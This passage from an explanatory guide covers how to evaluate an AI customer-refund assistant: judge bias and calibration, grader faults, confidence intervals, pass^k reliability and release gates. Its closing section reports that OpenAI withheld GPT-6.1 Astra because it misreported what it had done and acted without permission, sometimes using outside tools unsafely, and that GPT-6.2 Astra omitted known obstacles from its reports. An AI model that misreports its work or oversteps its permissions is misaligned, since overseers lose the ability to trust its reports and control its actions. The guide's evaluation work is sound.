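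Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, and the true difference lay well outside the confidence interval.

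The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's, so it was barely better than guessing on Gemma's. The correction divides by the amount above 1, so when that amount is small, any mismatch in error rates is magnified. Even separate calibration can't make a very weak judge reliable. A different method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts to refine that estimate. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14 or 15 points.

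The shop should therefore label some replies from each version it compares and report the judge's error rates for each. If the rates clearly differ, it shouldn't use the same calibration for both versions. If the judge is weak on either version, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method with the most favorable result.

### Order, length, tone and a judge's own output

Research on judge bias helps explain why error rates change. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described how judges could favor an answer because of its position, its length or the fact that they had written it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) recounts this history and compares judges from 2024 and 2026 on the same tests.

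The order in which answers appear now affects judges' verdicts much less than it did. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped two answers, two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the same prompt was repeated. None of the five judges from 2026 changed more than 6. Many teams run each comparison in both orders as a precaution, but this doubles the cost and can lower accuracy. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. A team using a current judge should check whether it needs the precaution before adopting it.

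The evidence on length is mixed:

- All five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to turn against a better answer after someone padded it.
- *Judging the Judges* found that three judges preferred expanded answers, a Claude judge preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.
- *Reliability without Validity* measured almost no length bias in 21 judges, but cautions that it used only one type of comparison.
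- When eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, an answer twice as long placed 1.31 positions higher on average, according to Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

These results may be compatible. Padding adds words without information, whereas a naturally longer medical answer may be more complete, which was one of the criteria in that study. The direction also varies by model, so the shop should test its own judge by padding some good refusals and seeing whether the verdicts change.

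Tone matters more for a refund assistant, since it often replies to upset customers. Lukassen and colleagues found that cheerful, sad, angry or fearful wording still swayed judges from 2026. Tone was also the strongest bias they found in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no explanation. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made answers less clear, so tone might not explain the whole drop. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the other judges, so a shop that grades thousands of replies will be tempted to use them.

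A judge's preference for its own output is harder to measure, since a model may rank its answers first because they are the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) both criticize earlier studies for not separating bias from quality. Ansari and colleagues avoided this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. They used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and 620 questions from practicing doctors. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

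Those rankings were blind, and naming the model behind each answer reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places, so hiding names does little to prevent the bias. The judges are probably responding to familiar style or reasoning. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but it doesn't show which rankings were right.

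Pombal and colleagues tested judges on criteria that code could check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a test, so they could compare each verdict with the correct one. On a coding benchmark, most judges were still more likely to miss a failure in their own output than in the output of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so, although it made few errors and was the most accurate judge overall. On a benchmark about following instructions, this bias was statistically significant for only two of twelve judges. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

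Judges may also favor AI writing over human writing. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that found signs of this in clinical answers. The preference seemed to depend more on an answer's length and language than on whether the judge could tell who wrote it. This is a particular risk for the shop, which wants the assistant's replies to be at least as good as its staff's. A judge could rate them that highly when customers would disagree, especially if the judge and the assistant run on the same model. The shop should use a judge from a different model family and calibrate it on staff replies as well as the assistant's.

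### Faults in code graders

Code-based graders aren't biased toward their own writing, but their mistakes can have larger effects because they recur every time. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce published research. Besides the grader that rejected "96.12", an Anthropic researcher found ambiguous instructions and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. Because the agent harness changed along with these fixes, the 53-point rise doesn't show how much the grading errors alone had lowered the score.

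Anthropic also describes a fault that the evaluation organization METR found in its own tests of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Several tasks asked an agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that stopped at the target, as instructed, failed, while models that ignored the target did better. A grader for the refund assistant could make the same error if it accepted only refunds below $100 when the policy allows refunds of exactly $100. It would then penalize an assistant for following the policy but not for being needlessly strict.

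Graders can also be too lenient, and these faults attract less attention because people rarely complain about an undeserved pass. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the graders of 267 existing tasks before reusing the tasks in a new benchmark. It discarded 45 tasks because of confirmed faults. In 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

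### Can a model write the grader?

A team could save time by asking a model to write its code graders. Yin and colleagues tested how well this works on 222 tasks, including customer-service tasks, function calls and software repairs. Each model received a task's instructions and environment and wrote a program to pass or fail any attempt at the task. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden attempts, some valid and some invalid, including attempts to cheat.

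All 19 models wrote graders that were better at rejecting invalid attempts than at accepting valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, but its graders accepted only 67.4% of valid attempts, while rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Across the models, graders accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid attempts. They accepted an average of 27.7% on tasks that depend on an agent's interactions or the state of its environment, the type of task most like the shop's refunds.

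Most of the wrong rejections came from graders that rejected every attempt at their task. In a sample that Yin and colleagues read closely, the cause was often that the grader checked for a condition that wasn't in the task. One grader for a credit-card task had a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless lookup, so it rejected all nine valid attempts. Another identified office products using a list of keywords that didn't include headphones.

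The models had tested their graders, but some tried only solutions that fit their own mistaken assumptions, and others never confirmed that a valid solution would pass. Giving GPT-6 Astra more reasoning effort barely changed its overall score.

The shop is better placed than these models were, because Yin and colleagues withheld the reference solutions from them. If someone at the shop has written a correct solution, running the grader on it will expose a grader that rejects everything. A model can therefore usefully draft graders if a person supplies solutions to test them.

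### Reference solutions and transcripts

A single reference solution shows that a task is possible and that its graders accept one way of doing it. It can't show whether they accept other valid ways or reject invalid ones. For the broken lamp task, in which a $140 refund needs approval, the shop could prepare several runs:

| Prepared run | Correct verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Files an approval request and tells the customer | Pass | The grader rejects everything |
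| Asks for a photograph, then files the request | Pass | The grader accepts only one path |
| Pays $140, then files the request | Fail | The grader ignores the order of events |
| Pays $100 and then $40 without approval | Fail | The grader checks each payment on its own |

The shop should run these whenever someone changes a grader. They can only reveal faults that somebody has thought of, so a person also needs to read transcripts from real trials. Anthropic says it doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some of its transcripts. A transcript can show whether the assistant made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Anthropic has found that when a capable model fails every one of many trials of a task, the task is usually broken.

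The reader should include trials that passed, since a lenient grader's mistakes are among them. For the refusals, an employee might read 20 passes and 20 failures after each major change and grade them before looking at the judge's verdicts. The team can add any reply the judge got wrong to the set it uses to improve the judge's instructions. It should not add replies to the held-out set because the judge got them wrong, since that would make the judge's error rates look worse than they are.

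## How many test cases and repeated runs are enough?

Even a perfect grader leaves a pass rate uncertain, because the harness tries only some of the requests that customers could send, and the assistant might reply differently another time. If the refund assistant passes 40 of 50 tasks, its pass rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points either way. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. The margin comes from a standard formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies to language models:

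```text
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 - p) / n )

p = pass rate      n = number of independent tasks, each tried once
```

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, so the shop would need 200 to get within 5.5 points. The formula is also unreliable near 100%. If all 50 tasks pass, it gives a margin of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, runs from 93% to 100%.

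### Choice of tasks and variation between runs

Miller treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The pass rate then has two sources of variation. Another sample might have contained harder tasks, and the assistant might have done better or worse on the same tasks in another run. The two add up:

```text
variance of the pass rate = ( B + W/K ) / n

B = variance between tasks, because some are harder than others
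W = average variance between trials of the same task
K = trials of each task      n = number of tasks
```

Extra trials reduce only the part that comes from W. Suppose B and W are both 0.08 for the refund assistant. They add up to 0.16, which is p × (1 − p) at a pass rate of 80%.

| Tasks | Trials of each | Total trials | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 11.1 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 8.6 points |
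| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 7.9 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 5.0 points |

With 50 tasks, running more trials cannot bring the margin below 7.8 points. A team that runs each task five times and enters 250 as n in the first formula will report a margin of 5.0 points when the real one is 8.6.

Sometimes, though, only the tasks in the suite matter. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. If the shop wants to know whether it has fixed 50 particular faults, it needs benchmark accuracy. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, and five trials of each task give a margin of 3.5 points. To estimate how customers will fare, the shop needs generalized accuracy, which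 has a wider margin of 8.6 points. That margin assumes the tasks are a random sample of customers' messages, so it doesn't cover the bias in a suite built from past failures.

Scores can vary widely between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two agent harnesses and two temperature settings. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.) They ran each combination ten times. The gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across combinations.

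Setting the temperature to 0, which should in theory make a model give identical output each time, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the output. In two runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (pieces of words) and then phrased its next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

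Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the behavior under test, and it may turn variation between runs into variation between tasks. For example, the assistant might always pass a task it used to pass 60% of the time, and always fail one it used to pass 40% of the time. More trials of the same tasks can't average out that variation. The shop should test at the temperature it will use with customers.

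### Related tasks

The formulas so far assume that each task adds new information. Suppose an employee made the shop's 200 tasks by writing 20 situations and asking a model to word each one in ten ways. An assistant that misunderstands the rule on engraved gifts will probably fail all ten messages about them.

If tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, it grows 5.5 times. The margin on an 80% pass rate rises from 5.5 points to 13, which is wider than the margin for 50 unrelated tasks.

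Clustered standard errors correct for this without estimating the correlation first. For each group, the team adds up how far the scores are above or below the overall pass rate and squares the total. It then adds the squares from all the groups, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks. When Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, it nearly doubled.

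The method works for any grouping, such as messages from the same customer, translations of one message or repeated trials of one task. But it needs a reasonable number of groups, and with only 20, the result is a rough estimate. The shop would benefit more from adding situations than from writing an eleventh wording of each existing one.

### Comparing two versions

Most release decisions compare a new version with the old one. Suppose the true pass rate falls from 80% to 77%. This is a realistic size to look for, since one company discovered a drop of 3% only after a real release. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (its significance level). The number of tasks it needs is:

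```text
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

V = variance of the difference between versions on one task
d = the difference to detect, here 0.03
```

If each version is tested on an independent sample of tasks, V is the sum of the two variances, 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.337. The shop then needs about 2,900 tasks per version.

A comparison needs far fewer tasks if both versions run the same ones, because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. Suppose the results differ on 10% of tasks, with 6.5% passing only in the old version and 3.5% only in the new one. The variance of the per-task difference, V, falls to 0.10 − 0.03², or 0.0991, and about 860 tasks are enough to detect the 3-point drop.

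The team gets this benefit only if the harness saves each task's result. If 56 of 860 tasks pass only in the old version and 30 pass only in the new one, the pass rate has fallen by 26 tasks, or 3.0 points. The 95% interval for the fall is 0.9 to 5.1 points, so the new version is very probably worse. If the team had kept only the two pass rates, the interval would run from a fall of 6.9 points to a gain of 0.9, and the team couldn't tell whether the new version was worse.

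Extra trials help much more when comparing two models task by task than when estimating a single pass rate. The task-by-task comparison removes most of the variation in difficulty, so much of what remains is variation between runs, which extra trials average out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this pattern across many benchmarks and pairs of models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Pairing the questions or averaging over many answers each reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, so the pattern may be weaker for qualities such as tone.

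The shop can run the old version twice to find out how much repeated trials would help. Suppose 8% of tasks give a different result the second time. Variation between runs then accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.0991. Five trials per task would cut that part to 0.016, and the shop could detect the same 3-point fall with about 306 tasks instead of 864.

This design takes more computing, with 3,060 trials per comparison instead of 1,728, but there are far fewer tasks to write. If a task costs $10 to write and a trial costs 10 cents, the smaller suite saves $5,580 at the start and costs about $133 more per comparison. It remains cheaper overall for roughly the first 40 comparisons.

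Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times to run a whole benchmark. With the typical variation in their experiments, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each version, and a gain of 1 point takes 36. These numbers account only for variation between runs, so they apply to accuracy on the benchmark's 500 tasks and can't establish that an agent would also do better on other tasks.

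A new team doesn't need this much precision. With a separate sample of 50 tasks for each version, the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in pass rate from 80% to about 55%. That fits Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks. But a suite of that size is too small to use later as evidence that a small edit did no harm.

### When no failures appear

For some requirements, such as the $100 limit, the shop hopes to see no failures, but a feature that passes every trial may still fail sometimes. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the upper 95% bound, which is close to 3/n. If there are no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate is therefore probably below about 1%.

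The earlier suggested target of no refund-limit violations in 600 trials gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the violation rate. If 600 customers a month ask for more than $100, that still allows up to three unapproved payments a month. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even hundreds of trials can miss a rare fault. If the assistant pays without approval once in 200 requests, there is a 22% chance that 300 trials will all pass. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. This is another reason to enforce the limit in the payment code and use trials to look for ways around it.

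The trials must also be independent, and the grader must recognize a violation. Running 30 tasks 20 times each makes 600 trials but covers only 30 situations. If the assistant always gives in to customers who claim to be lawyers, and none of the 30 messages includes that claim, repeating them will never reveal the fault. For rare failures, the shop should prefer 600 different messages to repeats of a few.

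### One success or every success

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). Its chance of at least one success in three trials is 98%.

pass@k suits products where one good result is enough and someone or something can recognize it. A coding tool might write five versions of a fix, run the project's tests on each and keep one that passes. pass^k suits products where each attempt counts, such as the refund assistant. For the shop, pass^3 is the chance that three customers with the same problem all get the right result.

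Two assistants with the same pass rate can have very different scores on these measures:

| | Single trial | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task passes 75% of the time | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Three quarters of tasks always pass and the rest always fail | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The assistant in the bottom row is easier to manage. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a team can target failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not ones that change from run to run. If the shop's assistant always fails on engraved gifts, the shop can send those requests to an employee.

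Because tasks differ in this way, a team shouldn't calculate pass^k by raising the average pass rate to the power k. It should estimate the figure for each task and then average over tasks. If a task passes in c of n trials, the estimates are:

```text
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) = number of ways to choose b items from a
```

Suppose the lamp task passes in four of six trials. Of the 20 possible sets of three trials, 4 contain only passes, so pass^3 is 20%. All 20 sets contain at least one pass, so pass@3 is 100%.

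Estimating how often a model will solve a task five times in a row by raising its single-try success rate to the fifth power can be badly wrong. Bjarnason and colleagues tested several models, including DeepSWE-preview, which solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try in one agent harness. By that calculation, it would solve 0.5% of tasks five times in a row, but it solved 15.5%. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries (pass@5).

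### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how far strong models fall short when they have to be right every time. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill with small changes in names, order or layout. The Google researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question.

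The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer a family of four questions correctly on all 16 tries, four per question. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small gaps between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right.

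If each try independently had a 97% chance of success, a model would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures are concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Most families that a top model failed had only one troublesome question, so a team that tests a single wording could easily miss it.

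Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were building the test, so the 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they did not repeat them or answer the variants, so there is no equivalent figure for them. The result is still relevant to a shop that asks customers for photographs, because 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception. The shop could use the same design with four photographs of similar damage and four trials of each, and count a pass only if the assistant makes the right decision all 16 times.

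### Reliability of agents

Agents that take many steps have more opportunities to vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks for a general assistant, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench without known errors. The researchers, from Princeton University, measured four aspects of reliability:

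- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that does.

A task's score for consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that pass. An agent that always passes scores 1, one that passes four times in five scores 0.36, and one that passes about half the time scores close to 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is hard to interpret without the pass rate. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for consistency of results, and the agent that ranks first for reliability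 scores 0.83.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. On the airline tasks, the most common rule violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which is directly relevant to a shop that lets an assistant issue refunds.

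The evidence has limits. The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and different weights could change the trend. With only 26 airline tasks, the choice of tasks gives an 80% pass rate a margin of error of about 15 points. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to be more reliable the less people supervise it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful if an employee reviews each answer, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The shop could therefore release the assistant first to draft replies for its staff, and let it pay customers directly once it is more reliable.

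### What a mixed model adds

Simple averages treat every task alike. Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how capable each AI model is and how difficult each question is from the same set of results. In a simple version:

```text
ln( p / (1 - p) ) = capability - difficulty

p = chance that the AI model answers the question correctly
```

An AI model with a capability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 73% chance on one of difficulty 1. The method is "mixed" because it treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider range. This lets it estimate generalized accuracy, including how an AI model would do on similar questions outside the test.

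Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals, so an evaluator could distinguish more closely matched models without writing more questions. The method requires extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies, but provides some ways to check them.

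The mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares two reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task was to answer questions about small tables of data, and the other was to judge whether arguments were logically valid. Results varied more from question to question on the table task, and more from run to run on the argument task. An evaluator with money for more testing should probably add new questions to the table task but repeat the existing questions in the argument task.

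The estimated difficulties can also reveal doubtful questions. On GPQA-Diamond, they correlated only weakly with the question writers' difficulty labels. A task that the shop considers easy but that almost every version fails would stand out in the same way.

For two versions that run the same tasks, the task-by-task comparison is simpler and usually sufficient. A mixed model is more useful when the shop has tested a dozen versions on suites that changed along the way. If the shop added 50 hard tasks in June, the average score will fall in July even if the assistant is no worse. A mixed model can use the tasks that both suites share to separate the effect of harder tasks from a change in the assistant.

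## How do test results decide whether a feature ships?

A release gate is a rule for deciding whether to ship, hold or reject a change based on evaluation results, such as the pass rate and its margin of error. The team should write the rule before it sees the results, because people who have spent a month on a new version can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

### What runs when

Running every test on every change would be slow and expensive, so teams run small suites often and large ones rarely. If a trial costs 10 cents, the shop could use this schedule:

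| When | What runs | Cost | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each code change | Ordinary tests of the payment function, and 30 quick tasks | $3 | A failed payment test blocks the change; a failed task prompts a closer look |
| Each night | 300 tasks, once each | $30 | Someone investigates if the pass rate stays low for several nights |
| Before a release | 1,000 general tasks and 600 on the refund limit, for both the old and new versions | $320 | The release gate decides |

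The suite is frozen for the release run, so nobody changes the tasks, graders or settings until both versions have finished. Otherwise, a difference between the versions might come from an edited task. The new version must stay fixed too, because if someone improves the prompt after the run, the shop will release an untested version.

GitLab's *Testing and Validation* describes how the company checks changes to Duo Chat, the assistant in its software-development platform. When a developer proposes a change, an evaluation can run automatically or be started manually, so the team can see how the new code or prompt affects replies before it reaches production. Some test questions refer to a particular record, such as "Summarize issue #123", so a script fills the test database with the same records and ID numbers every time. GitLab manages the questions and the script separately, so a careless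 edit to either could break the test.

Results from a single small run are noisy. If each of the 30 quick tasks passes 98% of the time, a harmless change has a 45% chance of failing at least one. Developers will soon start rerunning the tests until they pass, which will also let through some real faults. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) therefore advise against blocking a code change because of one run, and recommend running tests in batches and tracking the pass rate over time. It is still reasonable to block a change when a test of the shop's payment function fails once, because that function's result doesn't vary from run to run.

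For quick tests, Mullen and Gunderman recommend checking a single observable action, such as whether an agent searches the web when someone asks about the weather. If that check fails, the developer knows what to fix, whereas a two-point drop on a long benchmark could have many causes. They also use long end-to-end tests.

### Limits, comparisons and trade-offs

The simplest gate is an absolute threshold. GitLab gives two examples for a feature that explains things to users: at least 85% of explanations are technically correct, and 95% of responses arrive within 3 seconds. GitLab says that for some new measures, a team won't know the right threshold until users have given feedback.

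When comparing a new version with the current one, a team only has to decide how much loss is acceptable, not what score counts as good. Teams often require "no significant loss", but that rule is too easy to pass when the test suite is small. Suppose the new version scores 2 points lower, with a 95% interval from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 2. The loss isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could easily be 5 points. A better rule is to release only if the interval excludes any loss larger than the team will accept. A team with too few tasks then has to collect more evidence before release.

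Small losses can also accumulate. If the shop accepts a loss of up to 2 points per release, its pass rate could fall by 10 points over five releases without any of them failing the gate. The shop should also compare each new version with a fixed older one, or set a minimum pass rate.

Trade-offs are unavoidable when a better version is slower or more expensive. Suppose a new model costs 3 cents more per conversation and raises the success rate by 1.6 points. With 10,000 conversations a month, the shop pays $300 more and has 160 fewer failures. If each failure costs $5 in staff time, the change is worth making because it saves $800 in staff time, more than the added $300. This calculation should apply only to versions that meet the absolute limits, because cheaper replies shouldn't compensate for unapproved refunds. GitHub also applied its limits before weighing trade-offs when it chose a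 model for secret scanning.

### A gate for the refund assistant

The shop's gate might look like this:

```text
Run the exact version to ship and the current version
on the same frozen suite.

REJECT if
  any refund above $100 goes out without earlier approval

HOLD if
  fewer than 99% of replies pass the policy-statement check
  overall success may have fallen by more than 2 points
  any slice named in advance has fallen significantly
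  more than 5% of replies take longer than 20 seconds
  the average conversation costs more than 10 cents

SHIP otherwise
```

Suppose a developer rewrites the prompt and switches to a newer model, with these results:

| Measure | Current version | New version | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved refunds above $100 | 0 of 600 | 0 of 600 | Pass |
| Policy statements supported | 99.1% | 99.3% | Pass |
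| **Overall success (1,000 tasks)** | **91.0%** | **92.6%** | **Pass** |
| Ordinary returns (500 tasks) | 93% | 96% | Pass |
| Damaged goods (300 tasks) | 90% | 94% | Pass |
| Late deliveries (100 tasks) | 90% | 91% | Pass |
| Engraved gifts (100 tasks) | 85% | 73% | **Hold** |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrive | 11 seconds | 14 seconds | Pass |
| Cost per conversation | 5 cents | 8 cents | Pass |

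The two versions differ on 80 of the 1,000 tasks. Of these, 48 pass only in the new version and 32 only in the old one. The interval for the overall change runs from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of 3.4, so it excludes a loss of more than 2 points. But on engraved gifts, 16 tasks pass only in the old version and 4 only in the new one. The interval for that drop is about 4 to 20 points, so the gate holds the release.

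The decision to hold the release is right even though the new version would benefit the average customer today. The new version is better overall only while less than about 21% of messages are about engraved gifts. If that share reaches half in January, the success rate will be 83.9% with the new version and 88.3% with the old one.

The shop could fix the prompt, or it could keep the old version for engraved gifts and use the new one for everything else. On this suite, the combination would succeed on 93.8% of tasks, more than either version alone. But the code that detects messages about engraved gifts would sometimes be wrong, so the combination has to go through the gate as another new version.

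The slice rule works only if the slices are large enough. With 25 engraved-gift tasks, the same 12-point fall might mean that 4 tasks passed only in the old version and 1 only in the new one. That could easily happen by chance, so the gate would let the release through. With many slices, one may also fail by chance, so a failed slice should put the release on hold rather than reject it, so that someone can add tasks and check again. If a manager ships despite a hold, the release record should give the manager's name and reason.

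### A study of a release gate over 38 runs

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, reports what happened when one team used a gate like this for four weeks. The product was a marketing-analytics assistant that the company was still using only internally. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and divided its work among eight specialized agents. Each time developers merged code into the main version, a harness put between 13 and 133 test scenarios to the assistant and measured five things:

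| Measure | Needed to promote | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept during multi-turn research | At least 90% | 100% every time |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrived | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Evidence cited where the task required it | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

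The gate promoted a build (a version of the software) if it met all five thresholds. It rolled the build back if any measure was below 70% of its threshold, and otherwise held it for engineers to examine. Over more than 20 internal releases, the gate promoted 36 runs, rolled back 2 and held none.

Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when the assistant cited evidence in only 50% of the tasks that required it, below the 56% threshold for a rollback. Task success was 100% each time, so a gate that checked only task success and speed would have promoted both. Removing the safety measure would not have changed any decision. The gate was also practical to run, since a typical run took about seven minutes and each extra test added about six seconds.

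This supports measuring several qualities separately, but two rejections are little evidence that the thresholds were right. Before the study, task success was about 92% to 95%, well above the 80% threshold. The gate didn't compare builds with each other, so it would have promoted a build whose task success had fallen from 98% to 81%. Evidence coverage was always 50%, 86%, 90% or 100%, which suggests that it depended on a small number of tests.

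Maiorano also reports that no promoted build led to a later rollback. But rollback decisions came from the same gate, so the absence of rollbacks doesn't show that the promoted builds were good. There were no outside customers whose complaints could have revealed a mistake.

A separate check on 60 test cases found that the gate's verdicts matched human judgment poorly. Two people graded the replies without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the harness on 67% and 63% of cases. Much of the disagreement arose because 16 of the 20 failures were slow replies, and a reader can't see how long a reply took. However, a model judge also rejected 9 of the 40 replies that had passed, for faults such as cut-off text and invented product features. A team that copied this gate would need a better check of the content of its replies.

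The paper's pseudocode also wrongly treats a low value as bad for every measure, including response time, so a build would fail for being too fast. That code would have promoted none of the 38 runs. The recorded decisions show that the team's real gate worked differently, but the mistake is easy to make. The shop should test its own gate with invented results, including a very fast version and a very slow one, before relying on it.

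### GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests can also stop a major commercial release. OpenAI had planned to bring its model GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On September 28, it dropped the release over safety concerns researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*) reports that the model OpenAI decided not to release was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Testers could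 have missed both faults if they had scored only completed tasks.

Jain said OpenAI's new model "didn't quite meet the bar" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). She didn't give a score or threshold in that statement, so it is unclear whether the model broke a written limit or managers judged the results as a whole.

A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. In a test summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI released it despite this known regression, which was in an area close to one that had helped stop GPT-6.1. People have to decide how much of a regression is acceptable, even when a gate can identify it.

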